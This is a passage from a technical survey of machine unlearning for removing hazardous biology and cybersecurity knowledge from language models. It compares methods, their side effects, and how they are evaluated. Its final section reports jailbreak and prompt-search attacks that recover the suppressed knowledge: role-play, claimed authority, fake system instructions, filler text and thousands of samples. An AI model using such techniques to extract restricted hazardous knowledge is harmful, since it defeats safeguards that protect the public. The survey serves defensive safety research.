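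These were strong results for the time. Three older unlearning methods lowered Zephyr's biology score only to between 43.8% and 59.5%, and they reduced its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. NPO later brought the same model close to chance too, but it lowered the MMLU score much more than RMU did.

RMU was also selective. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, and Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%. They had removed 122 biology questions from the public test because they were too sensitive. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to that on the public questions, both before and after RMU, so the effect extended to more dangerous material than the public test contains.

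### Fluent ignorance with ELM

RMU sets a target for the model's activations but not for its behaviour, and a model with scrambled activations may produce garbled text. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains the model to write about the domain as a novice would.

ELM gets its target from the original model. For each forget-set text, it calculates the next-token probabilities three times: with no added prefix, with a prefix attributing the text to an expert, $c_{\text{expert}}$, and with one attributing it to a novice, $c_{\text{novice}}$. It combines them as

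$$p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p(x_t \mid c_{\text{novice}}, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid c_{\text{expert}}, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how much more the token looks like a novice's work than an expert's, in the model's own estimation. Here is an invented example for the token after "the antidote to warfarin is vitamin", with $\eta = 1$:

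| Next token | No prefix | Expert | Novice | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "K" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| "C" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The model would now most often name vitamin C, a fluent but wrong answer. In medicine, this carries the same danger as AltPO's invented answers.

Training fits adapters in the early layers to match this target on the forget set and the original model's probabilities on the retain set. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues added a third loss, which trains the model on whole continuations generated with the formula so that it stays coherent over several sentences. Without it, Zephyr still forgot the material but wrote gibberish about it. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did not need this loss.

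They measured fluency by reverse perplexity, which is how unpredictable a separate language model finds the replies. Lower values mean more predictable text.

| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
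| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU are about equally effective at unlearning, but ELM produces much more natural text. On Llama, ELM is far more effective, but its text has higher perplexity than RMU's. RMU's lower perplexity may not mean better text. RMU left much of Llama's biology knowledge accessible, so the model may have kept answering, and repetitive text also has low perplexity. RMU's weak unlearning on Llama could be due to tuning. ELM also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where the biology score fell from 82.7% to 33.1% and MMLU from 80.8% to 78.4%.

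A model's replies after ELM can be fluent but meaningless. When asked a technical question about two families of virus, Zephyr replied "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and drifted into remarks about danger. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that some replies lack semantic coherence.

Activation measurements in Zephyr may explain why ELM's text is less garbled than RMU's. Both methods produce activations of abnormal size in the early layers when the model processes forget-set text. With ELM, the sizes return to normal by the middle layers, but with RMU they stay abnormal through the final layer. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this disruption in the later layers damages RMU's fluency.

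### Redirecting activations without changing any weights

RMU and ELM both need training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, which instead alters the activations while the model runs. A gate detects forget-domain questions, and a rotation changes how the model processes them.

The developer first prepares the gate. A small separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns each forget-set document into a vector, placing texts on the same topic close together. An algorithm groups these vectors into clusters. The developer then runs the documents through the language model and records each cluster's average activation at one layer, about a quarter of the way through the model. The average for the whole retain set, $r$, serves as a reference.

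When a user asks a question, the encoder turns it into a vector and compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the language model runs as usual. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the recorded activations of the matching clusters into a vector $p$ and removes the part that points in the same direction as the retain reference:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

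It rescales $v$ to the typical length of an activation, which gives $\hat v$, subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it from the hidden state $h$, and restores the original length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{h - \alpha \hat v}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v \rVert}$$

The hidden state rotates away from the forget-domain direction while its length stays the same. If $\hat v$ is perpendicular to $h$ and equally long, $\alpha = 0.2$ rotates the hidden state by about 11 degrees. RMU relies on making activations too large for later layers to handle, and Turani and colleagues keep the length fixed to avoid that disruption.

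On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues report corresponding scores of 28.20% and 57.50% for RMU, but they took those figures from earlier published results. The difference in forgetting is less than two points, and the standard error on each score is about one point, so the two methods perform about equally well.

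The gate provides much of the protection for other knowledge. When the researchers removed it, merged the clusters and steered every input, the usefulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU fell to zero. The gate fired on 86% of questions about the forgotten authors and 1% of unrelated inputs. The unmodified model handled the other 14% of questions about those authors.

Turani and colleagues also tested the gate with an instruction to refuse instead of the rotation. In the smallest Llama model, word overlap with the true answers was 0.80 with the instruction and 0.50 with the rotation. They argue that a refusal instruction leaves the probability of the correct answer largely unchanged. The overlap of 0.80 also suggests that the small model often ignored the instruction, so this is a weak test of refusal in general.

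GUARD-IT suits models that stay on a company's servers. Turani and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can recover the original model by running it without GUARD-IT. Being able to remove GUARD-IT could also be useful for keyed access, although they did not test this. After checking a physician's identity, a service could skip the rotation for that user and would not need a second model.

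### What a score near 25% shows about the weights

GUARD-IT's rotation lowered Zephyr's multiple-choice score from 43.10% to 26.47% without changing its weights. A model can therefore score near chance while its weights still hold all of the knowledge.

Such a score does show that the model no longer ranks the right option first when asked in the tested format. If its MMLU score is steady, general damage to the model is an unlikely cause. The result is useful evidence of what an ordinary user of a hosted model would get. But Shankar and colleagues are right that benchmarks such as WMDP can detect suppression but can't prove that the knowledge has been removed.

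Li and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to check for knowledge that the model's answers might not show. They trained it to pick the right option on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. After RMU, the probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. However, the probe reads the activations that RMU scrambles, so it could miss facts that remain in the weights. In Zephyr, RMU leaves the weights of 29 of the 32 layers unchanged. Li and colleagues allow that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and fine-tuning brought the cybersecurity score back up.

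A score after unlearning can also be too low. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained gates that weaken selected MLP neurons in an otherwise frozen model. On a related test that uses economics questions from MMLU, they reported a score of 14.2 after unlearning and counted it as the strongest forgetting. A model that knew no economics would score about 25 by guessing. A model that scores much lower over hundreds of questions must either systematically avoid the right option, which requires some information about which option is right, or fail to answer in the expected format. Neither shows that the model lacks the knowledge, so developers should aim for a score near chance rather than near zero.

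### Testing for suppression with activation signatures

In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test for suppression into their evaluation. Their targets are named people and other entities, which are narrower than a field such as virology. Their method, ERUF, first records MLP activations for prompts about the target and for prompts about other subjects. The difference between the two averages is the target's signature, a direction in which the activations move when the model processes the target.

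A small added module then splits each hidden state into a part along the signature and a part perpendicular to it. When the part along the signature is unusually large, the module shrinks it and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The module would be easy to switch off, so Mahmood and colleagues train its effect into an adapter. They use DPO with the model's reply under the module as the chosen response and its original factual reply as the rejected one, and add penalties on the factual reply and on the tokens of the target's name.

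Their test measures how often the model's replies contain the target's name. It also measures EL10, the total probability that the model gives to words associated with the target over the first ten generated tokens, divided by the same total before unlearning. If the name appears in at most 5% of replies and EL10 is below 1, they class the result as attenuation of the internal representation. If the name is equally rare but EL10 is above 1, they class it as obfuscation, because the model rarely names the target but gives related words more probability than before. If the name appears in more than 5% of replies, they class the result as unstable.

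| Model after ERUF | Replies naming the target | EL10 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.10% | 0.052 | Attenuation |
| Llama 3B | 0.00% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 14B | 0.52% | 0.035 | Attenuation |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 | Unstable |

Llama 3B never named the target, so a test of its replies alone would have rated the unlearning a complete success and missed the problem that EL10 reveals. On Llama 8B, indirect questions that used aliases, descriptions or related facts recovered information about the target 20.15% of the time, down from 63.89% before unlearning. This drop is consistent with the model's low EL10, but the model still retains a good deal of knowledge about the target.

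Mahmood and colleagues say that EL10 is a proxy and does not prove deletion. It is also less internal than their description suggests, because it measures output token probabilities rather than hidden states. Training lowers the probability of the target's name, and EL10 counts parts of that name when there are too few other keywords, so it partly measures what the training optimised. The cut-off is also lenient, since a model that kept 90% of the original probability would pass.

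The activation-patching test that Lee, Kim and Jo applied to DPO is more demanding because it examines hidden states directly. However, it requires a model that was never taught the knowledge being removed, and a developer restricting virology does not have one.

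## What happens to the rest of the model's behaviour

Damage outside the restricted domain is easier to measure than the removal of knowledge within it, because the restricted model can be compared with the original. Unlearning changes weights the model also uses for other subjects, so most methods include some protection for those subjects.

### How training protects other knowledge

The usual protection is a second loss on the retain set. In its simplest form, this is ordinary training on correct retain-set answers, as in the NPO experiments. A KL penalty instead compares all of the model's next-token probabilities with those of the reference model:

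$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose that after "Plants absorb carbon" the original model gives "dioxide" a probability of 0.8 and "monoxide" 0.1. Ordinary training pushes the 0.8 towards 1. The KL penalty holds both numbers where they were, so it preserves the model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Some researchers penalise the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities instead, and RMU's retain loss does the same with activations.

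Neither retain-set training nor a KL penalty is always better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, made Llama-2-7B-chat forget 10% of TOFU. NPO with retain-set training scored 0.53 for general usefulness and 0.16 for fluency, compared with 0.59 and 0.87 for the original model. With a KL penalty, NPO scored 0.45 and 0.89, but the model forgot less. With gradient ascent, usefulness fell to zero under the KL penalty but was 0.51 with retain-set training. On news articles, the two versions of NPO performed almost identically.

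The choice of retain examples can matter more than the choice of loss. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong and colleagues corrected a model's token scores with two small assistant models. They subtracted the scores of one trained on the forget set and similar retain examples, then added back the scores of one trained on the similar examples alone. General usefulness on TOFU was 0.63 with the 40 retain examples closest to the forget set and 0.15 with 40 random ones. The method relies on close examples by design, so the gap is probably smaller for other methods.

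RMU, by contrast, worked better with unrelated text. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that other methods had trouble with the standard biology texts. The suggested reason is that the forget and retain texts differ in many irrelevant ways, so a model can be trained to separate them without learning where the hazardous knowledge begins. The remedy was to build closely matched forget and retain sets.

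### Virology and general biology

The average MMLU score, which *ICCU* (2026) still uses to check for damage, covers about 14,000 questions, of which only 166 are on virology. In an early version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues published separate subject scores for Zephyr-7B, using RMU's forerunner:

| MMLU subject | Questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 144 | 65.3% | 64.6% |
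| Virology | 166 | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| All 57 subjects | about 14,000 | 58.5% | 57.0% |

The model lost one correct answer in college biology and 49 in virology, where its score fell to the level of guessing. Losing those 49 answers lowered the overall average by only 0.35 points. Getting every virology question wrong would have lowered it by 0.6 points.

This result fell short of what Li and colleagues wanted, which was to remove expert knowledge, such as how to reconstruct a virus, and keep the introductory material that MMLU tests. It would suit a developer who wanted to block all of virology. The same thing happens in cybersecurity. In the AGTAO experiments, gradient ascent with retain-set training lowered Zephyr's MMLU average only from 58.1% to 57.5%, but its computer security score fell from 65% to 37%. With RMU, the computer security score fell to 45%.

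Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far such damage spreads. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write questions about them. For a target topic $c$, they calculated the average loss of accuracy over all topics $c'$ at a given distance $d$:

$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}(c') - \text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}(c') \,\big|\, \text{distance}(c, c') = d\big]$$

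If the unlearning target is the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest topics include the anthrax bacterium, and slightly more distant ones include a data leak at a genetic testing company. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about 353,000 questions. Every method did the most damage close to the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became more distant, while with GradDiff it stayed low even on remote topics.

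Accuracy fell much less on the nearest Wikipedia questions than on WMDP. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings rather than concepts. That conclusion may be too strong, since RMU also lowered accuracy on the sensitive questions that Li and colleagues had kept out of the public test. The Wikipedia questions may instead cover more general material.

### Refusals and garbled replies

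A model can also keep its neighbouring knowledge but refuse to share it. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal as damage if the question is harmless, the forget set does not contain the answer, and the original model answered correctly. SudoLM's recall scores measure something similar. The worst of its TOFU models refused nearly 5% of the questions it should have answered.

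DPO with refusals as the chosen responses can do far more harm. When Cong and colleagues used it to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of TOFU, the model's general usefulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.01. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.24. A model that refused almost everything or one that wrote nonsense would score like this, so these scores are weaker evidence of excessive refusal than a count of refusals would be.

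Unlearned models often give nonsensical replies to harmless questions related to the removed topic. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated harmless questions from keywords in WMDP's biology texts. They kept 105 after removing invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. A language model graded Zephyr-7B's replies from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant incomplete or unintelligible text. None of the original model's replies scored 1, but 45.7% did after RMU. One incoherent reply was to a question about how virology relates to other sciences. The MMLU average fell by only about one point.

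The paper's headline figure of 98.7% needs more careful interpretation because Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that produced nonsense, and kept the successful ones. The result shows that such questions exist and can look unrelated to the forget set, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

Repairing the damage is difficult. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent and fine-tuned it on the questions it had failed. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average score on the keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10% of its replies to harmful questions became harmful again. With a KL penalty towards the original model, 90% became harmful again. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. No harmful replies returned, but the share of keyword questions with the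 lowest score was unstable, starting at 38.5% and moving to 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% over three rounds.

### Harmless questions that mention the restricted domain

A question can be far from the restricted domain and still contain a word from it. Dang and colleagues tested this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's biology texts. The correct answer stayed the same. These are Zephyr-7B's scores in per cent, with the type of retain loss in brackets:

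| Method | MMLU | MMLU with the term | MMLU with the term, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO (KL) | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO (squared error) | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO (KL) | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO (squared error) | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

The original model did slightly better with the term, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to a history question. Every unlearned model did much worse, and DPO with the squared-error loss fell to chance accuracy. The KL penalty worked better than the squared-error loss for DPO but worse for NPO.

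Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor. Unlearning links words in the forget set to disrupted internal states, so one of those words can trigger the disruption in any context. Unlike the trigger deliberately trained into SudoLM, this one is a side effect. In RMU, making the target activations larger strengthened the effect.

The proposed remedy adds small random noise to the reference model's internal states on retain text and trains the unlearned model to match the results. This makes the unlearned model less sensitive to small disturbances. Scores improved for all five methods in the table, while plain MMLU and WMDP scores changed little. However, the models relearned the forgotten material faster.

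*RA²* (2026) describes a more natural test than inserting a virus into a history question. The model gets a short question before the one that is scored, such as a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks before an algebra problem. The test compares accuracy on the same problem after a harmless question and after one close to the restricted domain, so any difference must come from the earlier question.

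### Keeping one permitted domain

All these methods start from a list of what to forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only what to keep and suppress everything else. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The second term is ordinary training on the permitted domain. The first resembles gradient ascent, but it uses text that the model itself writes, as a sample of everything it knows. For texts of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$,

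$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \text{uniform}) - T \log V$$

Training therefore pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this term has a minimum, which it reaches when the output is completely random. Software around the model detects nearly random output and returns a fixed refusal instead.

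In the medical experiment, the retain set was a collection of 52,000 medical instructions. The table gives accuracy on four medical multiple-choice tests, accuracy on MMLU, and the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts, all in per cent:

| Model | Medical tests | MMLU | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.7 → 36.1 | 31.3 → 24.9 | 52.5 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9 → 44.7 | 39.3 → 29.8 | 18.1 → 0.1 |
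| OLMo 2 1B | 33.9 → 35.4 | 34.5 → 24.0 | 14.2 → 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50.6 → 47.5 | 44.2 → 23.1 | 29.2 → 0.3 |

The models kept their medical ability but lost access to most other knowledge. GPT-5 rated their written medical answers about as highly as those of models fine-tuned on the same instructions without forgetting. OLMo 2 7B's score on school maths problems fell from 71% to 0.4%. For comparison, Sasaki and colleagues trained other models to forget 40,000 harmful examples. Those models resisted plain harmful questions, but the same jailbreaks succeeded 21% to 42% of the time.

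The researchers repeated the experiment with maths as the permitted domain. Attack success again fell to nearly zero on all four models, and maths scores stayed above those of the original models.

A permitted list is easier to define than a forbidden list when a product has one job and its developer can collect examples of that job. A hospital assistant needs to answer medical questions but not questions about poetry or tax law, and a list of everything it should not discuss would never be complete. For a general assistant that must avoid only virology, the forbidden list is much shorter. A permitted list does not separate good from bad uses inside the permitted domain. A model that keeps its medical knowledge may keep the facts about pathogens or overdoses that a developer most wants to restrict, and the published attack scores do not report results for such questions separately.

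Exclusive unlearning also suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Fine-tuning one of the models on 400 general instructions brought the attack success rate back up to about 40%.

### Does entangled knowledge set a limit?

If knowledge is as entangled in the weights as Shankar and colleagues describe, better training might reduce the damage to unrelated abilities but could never eliminate it.

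The best argument for a limit is that a model may be able to work out a removed fact from related knowledge, however its weights store facts. Warfarin works by stopping the body from recycling vitamin K. A model that still knows this and can reason may work out that vitamin K is the antidote, even after losing that fact. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the biochemistry or weaken the model's reasoning. Rinberg and colleagues accept that some damage is unavoidable for this reason, but they distinguish it from damage to topics that merely appear together in the training data.

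Cong and colleagues proved a narrower limit, which puts a number on the suppression-scope dilemma. If an untaught model would give a group of answers a total probability of $\rho$ and unlearning caps that total at a smaller $\alpha$, the two models' output distributions must differ by at least

$$\text{TV} \geq \rho - \alpha$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. If an untaught model would name some vitamin 90% of the time and training caps all vitamins at 10%, the distance is at least 0.8. This is a limit on suppressing whole groups of answers. It does not apply to a method that adjusts each answer separately, which is how Cong and colleagues' own method works.

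Rinberg and colleagues' measurements are also evidence against a fixed limit. The eight methods did different amounts of damage to the same model, and each method's damage curve was nearly identical across four base models. If entanglement in the weights determined the damage, the methods should have done similar damage to the same model.

AGTAO provides the best example of a method that avoids most of it. When the training step for forgetting, $g_f$, conflicts with the step for retaining, $g_r$, the method adds a penalty:

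$$\left(\frac{1 - \cos(g_f, g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma} \quad \text{if } g_f \cdot g_r < 0$$

The penalty grows as the two steps come closer to pointing in opposite directions, and $\gamma$ controls its shape. The penalty steers training towards changes that remove the target knowledge without undoing what the model should keep. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that Zephyr's score on WMDP cybersecurity fell from 44.0% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing, while its MMLU computer security score rose from 65% to 68%. That subject has only 100 questions, so the rise could easily be chance, but the gap between 68% and RMU's 45% is too large to dismiss as chance.

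This is only one result in one field, but it shows that a model can stop answering hazardous questions without losing related introductory knowledge. Some loss is probably unavoidable where permitted facts imply the restricted answer, but older methods caused larger losses in virology and computer security than this would explain.

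## Can prompting recover the restricted knowledge?

An attacker who can only send prompts has no realistic chance of guessing a random key, so they have to get the model to answer without one. Researchers have tried this mainly on unlearned models and have often recovered the answers. But a correct answer does not always come from the weights. The attacker may have supplied it, for example by mentioning vitamin K in a prompt about warfarin, or the model may have guessed. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests give the model so much new information that they re-teach it the material.

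### An attacker model that revises its questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods leave the model's weights unchanged. ICUL puts examples with a wrong answer into the prompt, and SPUL adds a few trained vectors to the input. Neither worked on larger forget sets. With 20 authors to forget, forget quality was only 0.006 for ICUL and 0.001 for SPUL.

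The researchers attacked the other four methods with 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, put each question into eight kinds of prompt: role-play, claims of authority, imitation system instructions, direct questions, hypotheticals, multiple choice, requests for structured reasoning and text to complete. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. After a failure, Llama-3.1-8B revised the prompt and tried again.

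| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Least successful kind | Most successful kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

By this measure, unlearning hardly protected the facts, even with a forget quality of 0.999. Claimed authority and imitation system instructions worked at least 82.5% of the time on every model. Multiple choice worked least well on all four models. Which questions leaked varied between models, with a correlation of at most 0.29 between any two models' leakage scores.

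Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. This test used a different criterion, counting a reply as a leak only if its word overlap with the true answer exceeded 0.3. A correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would share few words with an English reference, and the paper describes translating the questions but not the replies, so the low rate does not show that translation is harmless. The paper also gives no results on the translated questions for the model before unlearning.

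### What the success rate counts

The automatic judge was often wrong about which replies were leaks. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. One of the other three, from SimNPO, gave an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, but it scored 0.739 and counted as a leak. The judge also counted a wrong reply that scored 0.213 as a leak and missed a correct one that scored 0.190.

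A higher threshold would not solve this, because three of the audited replies repeated the training answer word for word but scored only 0.412, 0.629 and 0.646, all below the false answer about the parents. Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by noting that its scores correlate strongly with word overlap ($r = 0.924$), but word overlap has the same flaw. The false reply gets both facts wrong, yet it contains 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the right order.

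Some of the correct answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example of a successful attack, the SimNPO model names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti. Another successful attack produces the answer that the same author is male. A model that had never seen these authors might answer both questions correctly, but Gupta and colleagues did not attack such a model, so the share of the 72.8% to 84.3% that comes from guessing is unknown.

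The study also reports no success rate for the plain English questions. The direct prompts, which barely change the question, already succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so either the models leaked when asked almost normally, the criterion is too lenient, or, probably, both. Some leakage is certainly real, because NPO's model exactly reproduced a whole sentence that nobody could guess, about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise shaped an author's style. The study therefore shows that a model with high forget quality can still reveal what it was meant to forget, but the percentages are probably too high.

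Cong and colleagues included the missing control in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026). They asked 40 questions about forgotten authors after giving the model two other true answers about the same author, either in the same prompt or earlier in the conversation. The scores are word overlap with the true answer:

| Model | Answers in the same prompt | Answers earlier in the conversation |
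|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Never taught about the authors | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| GradDiff | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| Cong and colleagues' own method | 0.238 | 0.251 |

The never-taught model scores about 81% as high as the original, so most of the overlap comes from the supplied facts, the wording of the question and guessing. Recovery should therefore be measured by how far a model scores above this control. In the conversation test, the original scores 0.100 above it and SimNPO 0.115, so supplying related facts seems to have undone SimNPO's unlearning completely. Overlap of four-word sequences, which is less likely to occur by chance, shows the same pattern, with scores of 0.248 for SimNPO, 0.244 for the original and 0.120 for the never-taught model.

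The NPO model scores well below the never-taught model. It reveals little, but an attacker could infer from such an unnaturally low score that someone had tried to remove knowledge about these authors.

### Thousands of attempts per question

A language model draws each token at random, so repeating a question can produce a different answer. If one reply reveals the fact with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent replies does is

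$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.005$, the chance of at least one leak is 39% for 100 replies and 99% for 1,000. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises unlearning tests that use only the most likely reply. It also describes how leaks build up within a reply. Once the model samples the first sensitive token, it assigns much higher probabilities to the ones that follow, as with "K" after "Vitamin" in the warfarin example.

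Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, compared repeated sampling with a search for better prompts. Their attacker model writes 1,500 variants of a question, keeps the 20 that reveal most and rewrites those. After five rounds, it has tried up to 4,220 prompts. The table shows success rates in per cent on 400 TOFU questions, for a Llama model with about one billion parameters, and on 100 WMDP biology questions, for Llama-3-8B:

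| Method | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, 1,000 samples | TOFU, prompt search | WMDP, plain question | WMDP, prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 22 | 33 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 | 25 | 60 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.0 | – | – |
| "I don't know" with DPO | 0.0 | 4.8 | 22.0 | 28 | 69 |
| "I don't know" with fine-tuning | 0.5 | 3.3 | 22.0 | 32 | 93 |
| RMU | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 | – | – |
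| GradDiff | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 21 | 31 |

Rybak and colleagues' judge was much stricter than Gupta and colleagues' and did not count near misses. The TOFU results are therefore better evidence of leakage, and they confirm that a model can withhold a fact when asked plainly but reveal it to a persistent attacker. SimNPO is the weakest method on TOFU but nearly the strongest on WMDP, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another.

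The attacker model used in the search knows the true answer, which no real attacker would. Its instructions forbid it to reveal that answer, but in one published example it put the author's home city into the question that asked about it. The target model had already named the city when asked plainly, but the judge had missed it. An attacker without the answer would also have to work out which of thousands of replies was true. The search also takes its questions from the forget set, whereas an outsider would first have to discover what the developer removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* treats that discovery as a separate attack, in which an attacker with only query access tries to identify the forgotten people and then reconstruct the questions.

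The WMDP column is especially hard to interpret. The search stops as soon as any prompt makes the right option the most likely of the four. If every rewording produced a new random guess, ten rewordings would be enough to succeed 94% of the time. In one example, the attacker model changed what the question was about, so choosing the right letter no longer answered the original question. GradDiff and SimNPO stayed near 30% despite thousands of attempts, but that could mean their answers hardly change whatever the prompt. Rybak and colleagues did not run the search on a model without the knowledge, which would have shown how often it succeeds by chance.

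### Recovering hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice tests

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tried a jailbreak in which an attacker model repeatedly refines its prompt. They dropped it because its prompts kept including clues to the answers, which contaminated the test. A check detected directly stated answers but not indirect hints.

In their main results for Llama-3-8B on WMDP biology, the best of several jailbreaks raised the SimNPO model's score from 26.1% to 60.1%, compared with 69.1% for the original model. This attack needs the model's weights. The two attacks that used only prompts never got above 26% on any of the five unlearned Llama models.

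One method did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The table gives biology accuracy in per cent for four of the methods. The last column shows the effect of putting ordinary school and college biology questions and answers before the test question.

| Method | Plain question | Better of two prompt-only jailbreaks | After ordinary biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | – | 63.6 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
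| NPO | 25.3 | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 55.8 |

ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice, lost most of its effect. Introductory biology could have helped the model work out a few answers but is unlikely to have taught it the expert material in WMDP.

An earlier study, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), makes that explanation even less likely. It tested eight unlearning methods with rewordings, translations and irrelevant filler text. One kind of filler raised the accuracy of Zephyr unlearned with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Corrected for guessing, the last two scores are about 43% and 55%. The filler contains no biology, so the knowledge must have come from the weights. With the filler, linear probes could also read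 the right answers from the hidden states again. None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery.

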